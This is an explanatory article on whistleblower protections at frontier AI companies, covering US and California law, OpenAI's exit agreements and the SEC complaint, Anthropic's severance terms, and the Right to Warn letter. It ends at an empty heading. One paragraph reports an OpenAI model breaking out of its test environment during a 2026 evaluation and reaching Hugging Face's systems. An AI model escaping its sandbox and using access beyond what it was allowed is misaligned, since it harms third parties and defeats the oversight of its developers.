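# Employee warnings at frontier AI companies: the public letters, the whistleblowing policies and what they protect

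## What an AI company employee can disclose, and what the law protects by default

A whistleblower at an AI company is an insider who helps to build advanced AI systems and reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The subject drew wide attention in 2024. That spring it emerged that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had made departing employees' equity depend on a promise never to criticise the company. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have since published internal reporting policies, and California has passed a law, SB 53, that protects some disclosures about catastrophic risk. The practical questions are whom an employee may tell if they believe a model is dangerous, and what the company can do to them for telling.

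AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models' risks. Their staff see how a model behaves in tests before its release, which safeguards failed, and what managers decided after reading the results, while outsiders see what the company chooses to publish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for new legislation on the grounds that employees "see AI's risks first". Koch leads a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is advocacy, but its premise is hard to dispute. However, much of what insiders know concerns dangers that aren't illegal. A company whose model deceives its testers may have broken no law, and most American whistleblower statutes protect only people who report breaches of law.

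### What the company can do to an employee

Most private employment in the United States is at will, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids the reason. Unfairness alone therefore doesn't give a dismissed employee a legal claim. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming someone because they reported a concern. To challenge it, an employee needs a law that forbids retaliation for the kind of report they made.

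A company's own promise not to retaliate may add little legal protection. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit that Koch leads, internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. At-will disclaimers are standard at American technology companies and usually leave management full discretion. This is the general practice, but a court might interpret a particular policy more favorably to employees.

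Contracts can also restrict what employees say, even after they leave. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism rests on public facts. An engineer who has signed only an NDA may tell a conference that her former employer is reckless, as long as she reveals no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid this. Either contract is a stronger deterrent when money depends on it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, the share in the company he had already earned, when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement in 2024. AIWI advises insiders to check, before they report anything, whether their equity and severance terms include clawback provisions, which let a company take back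 what it has granted.

### Whom the employee can tell

Internal disclosure is a report to a manager, compliance office or hotline inside the company. External disclosure is a report to a government authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general. Public disclosure is a report to the press, the public or a private outside body, such as an independent research group. The choice of route determines which laws apply, sometimes in ways a cautious employee would not expect. For example, one major federal statute protects a report to the regulator but not the same report to the employee's boss.

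An employee using any of these routes may also try to hide their identity. A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know who made it, and confidential if the recipient knows but promises to limit who else does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, accepts both kinds. Its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that anyone may send a tip anonymously, but an anonymous tipster who wants a financial award must act through a lawyer and give that lawyer a signed form. The SEC promises limited confidentiality to people who give their names. It will not release a name in response to a freedom-of-information request, but in a court case it may have to produce documents that reveal the name.

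How well anonymity protects an employee depends on how many people could have known the reported fact. If only six people saw a test result, for example, the company can narrow its search for the person who reported it to those six. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially where only a small group has access to the channel.

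### California's general rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so most of their staff would look first to section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. Because the test is whether a reasonable person could hold that belief on the facts known, an employee who turns out to be wrong about the law can keep the protection. An honest belief alone would not be enough.

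The report has to go to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. These recipients do not include journalists or outside researchers. The section also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

Within those limits, the section bars company policies that would prevent such disclosures and protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. It also forbids retaliation against anyone the employer suspects has reported or is about to report, which gives some protection to an anonymous reporter whose identity the company has guessed. An employee who wins may receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, along with other remedies, and the court may award legal fees. LawAI considers the penalty far too small to deter a company with more than $500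 million in revenue, and thinks the prospect of a lawsuit for damages and an injunction is a stronger deterrent.

The section does not cover contractors. LawAI regards this as a serious omission in AI, where companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but they would have to risk making the report before finding out. The section also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company could plausibly claim that much of what a safety report would contain, such as training methods or unpublished test results, is a trade secret. An employee would want to ask a lawyer beforehand how far this exception would defeat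 an otherwise proper report to a government agency.

The most important limit is that protection requires a violation. New York's law, by contrast, also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it covers contractors.

### Federal securities law

No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali and colleagues describe a patchwork of protections for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, which generally don't cover warnings about AI safety. The protections for reporting securities fraud come closest to covering them, because AI companies raise very large sums from investors and make claims to them about their products.

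A person whose original information leads to a successful SEC action with sanctions above $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. But the SEC can act only on possible violations of the securities laws, so an employee's safety concern has to involve one. For example, a company might have told investors that it had run safety tests when it had not.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created this programme, also allows a whistleblower to sue an employer for retaliation and to win reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee who reports only internally cannot sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank. Paul Somers alleged that Digital Realty Trust had dismissed him shortly after he told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. He had not told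 the SEC. The SEC's regulations at the time did not require him to, and the court of appeals had ruled in his favour. Justice Ginsburg wrote that Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", and that this definition governs the protection from retaliation as well as the awards.

Somers and the government had objected that the same misconduct by an employer would be punished or not depending on whether the employee had also reported to the SEC. The Court accepted that result because Congress wanted to encourage people to report to the SEC and could reasonably reserve the stronger protection for those who did.

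The SEC rewrote its rules in 2020 to fit the judgment. Under them, as the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) explains, the employee must have reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happens. Someone who tells a manager, loses the job and then writes to the SEC is too late for this protection. Someone who writes to the SEC first may be able to sue even if the company retaliates only because of a later internal report, provided that another law, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects that internal report. An employee who knows these rules therefore has a reason to go to the SEC before the company has had a chance to fix the problem, which could weaken internal reporting channels.

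Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, fills part of this gap. It protects an employee who reports suspected fraud to a supervisor, even if the employee never contacts the SEC. Its terms are less favorable to employees than Dodd-Frank's, as the U.S. Supreme Court set out. An employee must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 180 days, whereas Dodd-Frank allows a suit directly in federal court and a default period of six years. Sarbanes-Oxley also provides single back pay, while Dodd-Frank provides double. Congress wrote the Act with public companies in mind, so it offered less to the staff of privately held AI developers. That has begun to change with Anthropic, whose shares started trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A listing brings more employees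 under the Act, but the Act still covers only reports of fraud and breaches of SEC rules.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement such as an NDA (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule has a narrow exception for agreements about information from the legal representation of a client.

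The SEC has read the rule broadly. In 2023 it charged the games company Activision Blizzard over separation agreements that allowed former staff to report to government agencies but required them to notify the company if an agency then asked them for information. In the same year it charged Monolith Resources, a privately held company, so the rule can apply to an AI developer even if its shares are not publicly traded. Restrictive wording in a code of conduct or a training manual can also break the rule, and an attempt to impede reporting may count even if it fails. Whistleblowers relied on this rule in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

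However, only the SEC can enforce the rule. An employee whose NDA breaks it can send the agreement to the SEC as a tip but cannot sue under it. The rule also protects only communication with the SEC, so the same NDA may still lawfully stop the employee from showing confidential test results to a journalist.

### A dangerous release that breaks no law

Suppose an evaluator at a Californian company finds that a new model can guide people with no training through a serious attack on a hospital's computer systems. Her manager reads the results and approves the release anyway. No statute forbids the release, and the company has told its investors nothing false. Section 1102.5 does not protect her if she takes her concerns to the manager or the state attorney general, because she has no violation to report. The SEC has no jurisdiction. If she gives the results to a newspaper, she probably breaches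 her NDA, and neither section 1102.5 nor the securities laws protect her. The company may dismiss her at will. This was the general position in 2024, when the thirteen signatories published their letter complaining that the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 now protects some employees who report some very large risks.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. That seems right. She could argue that she was reporting a violation, because breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it. But section 1102.5 covers information that "discloses a violation", and those words fit badly with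 an accident that has not happened yet.

A test of illegality gives employers and courts a fairly clear line, whereas a test of danger could turn an ordinary disagreement about a product into a protected disclosure. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not taken those words to require a catastrophe. The standard is therefore workable, at least in public service, where employers have fewer trade secrets to guard. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to extend this kind of protection to AI workers, was still pending in November 2026.

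The gap also extended to AI companies' own safety commitments. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until SB 53 made such frameworks binding on large developers, no statute required a company to follow its published framework, so an employee who reported a breach was reporting something that was not in itself illegal.

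## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

In May 2024 several senior people left OpenAI, including both leaders of its long-term safety team, and hardly anyone who had left would say why. On 17 May Vox reporter Kelsey Piper offered an explanation. She had seen the company's exit agreement, which forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the main passages of her two reports. Within three months whistleblowers had taken the agreements to the SEC and members of Congress had written to OpenAI about them.

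### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units. The separation letter for a departing employee set a condition for keeping units that had already vested. The employee had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days", according to the Vox passage that Hasnain reproduces on a personal site.

Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for a release of claims, in which an employee gives up the right to sue the employer. An employee who refuses loses only money they had not yet earned, but those who refused OpenAI's version risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

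The release settled legal claims and also restricted what the signatory could say about OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces its key clauses. The signatory promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation, and to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Vox reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

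Employees could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign the exit agreement or if they signed and later broke its terms, according to the Vox passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's termination documents also expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. After one man declined the first version and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat and told him it could prevent him from selling his equity. This was a serious threat because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange. A former employee who commented on the LessWrong post recalled that chances to sell were intermittent, and that OpenAI had refused requests to donate the equity or give it to a colleague.

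The scope of the terms is disputed. One clause forbade signatories to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its investors, suppliers and staff. The LessWrong post interpreted this as a ban on almost anything that might damage the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves, and the post's writers conceded that he might be right. The commenter who had been unable to donate equity had assumed on signing that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But an employee with a week to decide whether to sign could not be confident that a court would agree.

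### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by 18 April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. His equity made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post from the following month. Sayidali and colleagues report that the equity was worth nearly $2 million, which would put the rest of the family's net worth at about $350,000.

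He refused to sign, which put his equity at risk but left him free to criticize OpenAI based on public facts. If he had signed, he could have kept the equity by never criticizing the company and concealing the reason for his silence. If he had signed and spoken anyway, he would have risked losing the equity and owing damages.

He was still under an NDA, so he could say he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership but could not support the claim with confidential documents. He had put most of his family's wealth at risk for this fairly narrow freedom. The freedom also mattered to other people because he could talk about the agreement itself, which those who had signed it could not do. The Decoder reports that he disclosed the terms to Vox.

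Hilton had made the opposite choice about a year earlier and signed, he later wrote, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The LessWrong commenter, who later worked with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. Signing had probably had some effect, they said, mainly because they wanted to be known as someone who keeps agreements. These two recollections don't show how many of the several hundred former staff withheld criticism because of the clause. The secrecy term made this hard to measure even at the time, because outsiders could not distinguish former employees who had no complaints from those who had promised not to voice them.

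### What OpenAI's executives knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 18 May that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had caught it about a month before, and he took the blame for the delay.

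Vox then published company documents that made both accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that contained clawback provisions. Kwon and OpenAI's vice president of people had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. According to Gizmodo, the documents suggested that Altman did know about the provisions.

The evidence against Kwon is stronger than the evidence against Altman. The separation letter was written to tell departing employees what they had to do, and it is short and states the condition plainly, so Kwon probably could not have signed it without learning of the condition. Altman's signature shows that he approved the company's power to take back equity and could have read about it. It does not prove that he had read the provision or knew how the company was using it against people who left. Chief executives sign long legal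 documents without reading them closely, though a clause affecting every employee's pay deserves close reading.

Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is compatible with all of this, but Hilton's decision shows that the threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. On 22 May Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

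### The release and its limits

OpenAI retreated the next day. In a memo to former employees, also shared with current ones, it said it had not canceled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. That meant Kokotajlo would keep his equity. OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which bar people from poaching a company's staff or customers. It told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

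It was unclear at first how many people this reached. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported "a majority" of past employees. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. It expressed suspicion that OpenAI had not written to everyone, and invited former staff who were free of the obligation to say so, which would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound.

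Piper disagreed in the comments. About half a dozen former employees she knew before the release had all told her that OpenAI released them, and many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and didn't receive the email, except people with mutual agreements. OpenAI had been less reliable about writing to those who signed before 2019, but in every case she knew of, it released them if they asked. Her evidence is better than the public count because people had little reason to announce their release, and someone still under the agreement could have contacted her anonymously.

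The exception for mutual agreements may have been important even if it covered few people. Under a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Piper said that Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had just resigned as chief scientist, had one, and that the OpenAI staff who left to lead Anthropic probably did too. Such people had seen OpenAI's decisions from close to the top. OpenAI could have released them from their promise not to disparage it while still keeping its own promise to them, but it chose not to.

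The release emails also differed in their wording. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to release recipients from the duty to keep the agreement secret as well. A person who had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was only a non-profit and gave no equity, received a narrower email that lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. This person wanted to announce the release but still had a duty not to reveal that the agreement existed, so they asked the human resources department for permission, which it gave. Others may have kept quiet because of the same duty.

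There was also some doubt about whether an email was legally binding. The commenter who had worked with METR pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone who had relied on its written assurance, but a cautious person might still want a signed amendment. In the passages of the memo that reporters quoted, OpenAI promised only not to cancel units and did not mention the other threat Vox had described, which was to keep former employees from selling them.

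The release left ordinary confidentiality duties fully in place. The same commenter thought these duties had always been a greater obstacle to criticism than the non-disparagement clause. The commenter also mentioned pressures outside any contract, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

### The complaint to the SEC

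Before July 2024, the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto filed a formal complaint with the SEC for one or more unnamed current or former OpenAI employees. According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), the complaint asked for an investigation of the agreements and of any misconduct they might have deterred employees from reporting. On 1 July, the firm sent a follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office also received the letter and gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

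The letter covered employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements as well as the exit papers. In it, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had obstructed reports to the government, whereas Vox had reported that former staff could not criticize the company in public. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024) counted at least four violations in the agreements, and a later letter from Congress quotes all four.

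The complaint's first allegation was that the non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Because the SEC is a third party, an anxious employee could easily have thought that the clauses prohibited complaining to it.

The second and most serious allegation was that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An employee who asks for consent reveals that she plans to report the company, which makes an anonymous tip impossible, and the company can refuse.

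The whistleblowers also objected that the agreements were themselves confidential. If an agreement contained illegal terms, the secrecy clause would discourage the employee from showing them to the agency that could act on them.

Finally, employees had to waive any SEC whistleblower award, which removed much of the financial incentive to risk reporting. The SEC's 2023 case against Monolith Resources concerned the same kind of waiver.

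The legal argument rested mainly on Rule 21F-17, which an agreement can violate through restrictive wording alone. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the law firm also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It also requires employers to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. The immunity is valuable to AI researchers who know about it, since their evidence may well consist of trade secrets.

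OpenAI did not publicly answer the four allegations one by one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that a spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Neither point fully answers the complaint. Removing non-disparagement terms would not remove a consent requirement from an NDA, and a policy that permits reports to the government may not help an employee whose contract appears to forbid them, because she cannot be sure which a court would follow.

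As of December 2026, no outcome at the SEC is publicly known. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without an announcement. The allegations are unproven and come from lawyers acting for one side, but they concern the wording of documents, so the SEC could check them by reading the agreements.

### The letters from Congress

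Senator Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. In the letter, he asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how many employees had sought its permission in that time to disclose information to federal authorities. The question about permission was a good test of the consent requirement, since any request would have left a record. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody was willing to ask.

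OpenAI had by then explained its policies to another group of senators, in a letter from Kwon dated 31 July. The account here relies on the summary of that letter in one that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, sent to Altman on 8 August (Senator Warren's office, 2024). Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, had informed them in May, and had sent a further message and updated the relevant documents in July. As summarized there, this claim is broader than the May release, which had left mutual agreements in force. Kwon also wrote that the employee handbook now made clear that staff may report to any government agency, and that OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024. If so, OpenAI was inviting employees to raise concerns while its exit papers still put at risk the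 equity of those who would not promise to stay silent after they left.

Warren and Trahan asked which document governs if the handbook and an employment agreement conflict. Employees would need to know this before relying on OpenAI's assurances, because the handbook's permission would do little to protect anyone who signed the earlier terms if the agreement prevails. If the handbook prevails, the whistleblowers' complaint is mostly about old wording that OpenAI has since overridden. Warren and Trahan also requested copies of the May and July messages, and asked how many reports the hotline had received and whether anyone who used it had been disciplined. They set a deadline of 22 August, a week after Grassley's.

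### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In the summer of 2024, after others raised the matter in an online discussion, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely included them in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

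Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, according to McCandlish. An employee who refused to sign a severance agreement would lose the severance pay offered but keep everything already earned, so the pressure to sign was much weaker than at OpenAI. Such clauses are also common in American severance agreements, and companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off.

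Confidentiality had kept OpenAI's agreements hidden for years, and Anthropic's agreements were confidential too. McCandlish at first wrote that some were "unclear" about whether people could disclose having signed. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

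Anthropic also promised not to enforce the old terms against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. This was narrower than a full release. For example, a former employee who wanted to criticize Anthropic's treatment of its staff could not be sure the promise covered that, and would have to ask. The former employee who had contradicted McCandlish later reported that Anthropic had released him from his agreement entirely. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honor mutual agreements.

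## The Right to Warn letter and the letters that followed

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

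Seven people signed by name. Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. They did not explain individually why they withheld their names, but the letter mentions that some signatories feared retaliation.

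In a post that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda wrote that he had nothing to report about his employer, Google DeepMind, or about Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every company trying to build AGI.

### The argument

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* begins with the harm AI could do, quoting AI companies, governments and researchers in nine notes. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". Since the companies had already admitted that AI could be dangerous, the signatories only had to show that the public might not hear about a danger in time.

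The Right to Warn letter argued that AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else. They also had a financial interest in avoiding oversight, and the signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome it. They probably had OpenAI in mind, where Sam Altman returned within a week of being dismissed by the non-profit board in November 2023.

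Employees could supply the missing information, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring the problem, and whistleblower law focused on illegal activity. A later report on frontier AI for California identified the same gap. In a passage that the advocacy group Encode (2025) quotes, the report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports, as in cybersecurity.

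Hilton's example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He thought it was well drafted, but the teams carrying it out might not get enough time to finish their work, and they would have nobody outside the company to tell. OpenAI could fire an employee who went public and sue them for damages. Its sign-on agreements had also threatened people with the loss of their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality, but OpenAI withdrew this term shortly before the letter appeared.

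The signatories addressed their demands to companies rather than legislators. A company can give up its own contractual rights without waiting for a statute, but it can usually withdraw a voluntary promise later unless it writes the promise into a binding contract.

### The four principles

The letter sets out its demands in four short principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained what information each principle covers and illustrated them with an imaginary company. He did not think they were precise enough to serve as laws, and expected whoever adopted them to work out the details.

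Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". In practice, it would have to remove non-disparagement clauses from its contracts, release people who had already signed them, and let critics sell their equity on the same terms as everyone else. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not yet ruled out excluding critics from equity sales. He told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars by giving an interview.

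This principle covers only opinions and public facts, so NDAs would remain in force. A company could still forbid former staff from criticizing how it treats its workers. The wording protects a critic's vested equity but not their job.

The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted each report to go to all of them at once, so that someone without a conflict of interest would evaluate it even if the company wanted to bury it. In his example, a report goes to every director, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter is within its remit, and to a technical expert at another government body. His example of a bad system is a hotline answered by a single director who can identify the caller.

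The independent organization would have to keep the details secret, but Saunders hoped it would be credible enough to say publicly that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. For this to work, the company could not control the organization's funding, and the company's NDAs would have to let employees send the organization confidential evidence.

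The signatories did not explain what would make anonymity verifiable, but the word suggests that employees should be able to check their anonymity themselves rather than rely on a promise. A form on the company's own network would fail this test because the company could record who opened it. An outside body could instead run the system, accept reports from personal devices through an anonymizing network such as Tor, and publish the software for independent experts to inspect.

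Recipients, however, need to know that an anonymous report really comes from an employee. A cryptographic technique called a ring signature could help. It lets one member of a group sign a message so that anyone can confirm that a member signed it, but not which one. But no technique can hide clues in the report itself about who wrote it.

The third principle asks companies to support "a culture of open criticism" in which employees could raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organization, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which can include anything not yet public. If managers said at internal meetings that they didn't care whether their system made fair decisions, an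 employee who repeated this outside the company would probably breach a typical NDA, even though the remark reveals nothing about how the technology works.

A company could adopt this principle by narrowing its NDAs so that they cover only trade secrets when the subject is risk, but changing its culture would be harder. Saunders imagined a company that invites staff to post about its safety work every month and then quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. Outsiders would see only the favorable posts and might conclude that all was well.

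Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until one exists, they said, employees should be free to go public. A company could therefore limit public disclosures by building the reporting process that the signatories wanted.

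Saunders gave the example of a company that promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. An employee called Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. If she had instead posted intellectual property on Twitter without trying the process, the principle would not protect her. The principle is harder to apply if the board reads the report carefully and replies that it considers the risk acceptable. Eve and the directors may then disagree about whether the process has failed, and the letter doesn't specify who decides.

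### The objections

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, forcefully criticized the letter. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but argued that the signatories were asking companies to give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgment. He also thought this would make safety work harder, because product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers reserved the right to denounce a launch afterwards.

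Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked her about ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections. But Achiam was mainly worried about disclosure outside the company, and Askell did not claim that her colleagues would have been as open if she had reserved the right to talk to reporters.

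The signatories asked for less than "carte blanche", since employees would have had to use an adequate process first. Achiam was right, though, that employees would decide for themselves whether a process was adequate and whether it had failed. An outside arbiter with access to the evidence could decide instead, but no such body existed in 2024.

Achiam proposed instead a narrower promise that would cover discussing risk without disclosing confidential material. He wrote that AI companies already tolerated public worrying about AGI as long as nobody shared secrets. If so, his proposal would have added little for current employees and left them unable to reveal confidential evidence. His description is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exit agreements.

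Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good, because the threat of leaks would damage trust and no company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He argued that in an extreme case employees should break the rules and accept the consequences, but he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist someone who raises an alarm. This would limit the harm to people who speak up without requiring a company to keep employing someone it no longer trusts. The weakness of his position is that it relies on individuals being willing to sacrifice their careers, and many people who know something important may not be.

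Some disclosures could also be dangerous in themselves. Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Publishing the details while the weakness still existed might have helped a thief, whereas a confidential report to a competent regulator would have carried much less risk. So although security is a good reason to restrict what employees tell the public, it is a poor reason to keep them from telling a government.

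Casey Newton raised a different objection in his newsletter Platformer, that the signatories revealed very little. According to *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton acknowledged the obvious reply that confidentiality agreements prevented the signatories from saying more.

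That reply is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, since people with nothing to reveal could say the same. Some signatories did become more specific within months. Saunders testified about security, and in August he and Kokotajlo alleged that the release of GPT-4 in India had violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures. But several of the incidents they listed had already appeared in the press, so the allegations were only limited evidence that their NDAs had been concealing serious dangers. The case for the letter does not depend on such evidence, however, because a reporting channel is useful even if the people asking for it have nothing to report yet.

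### OpenAI's response

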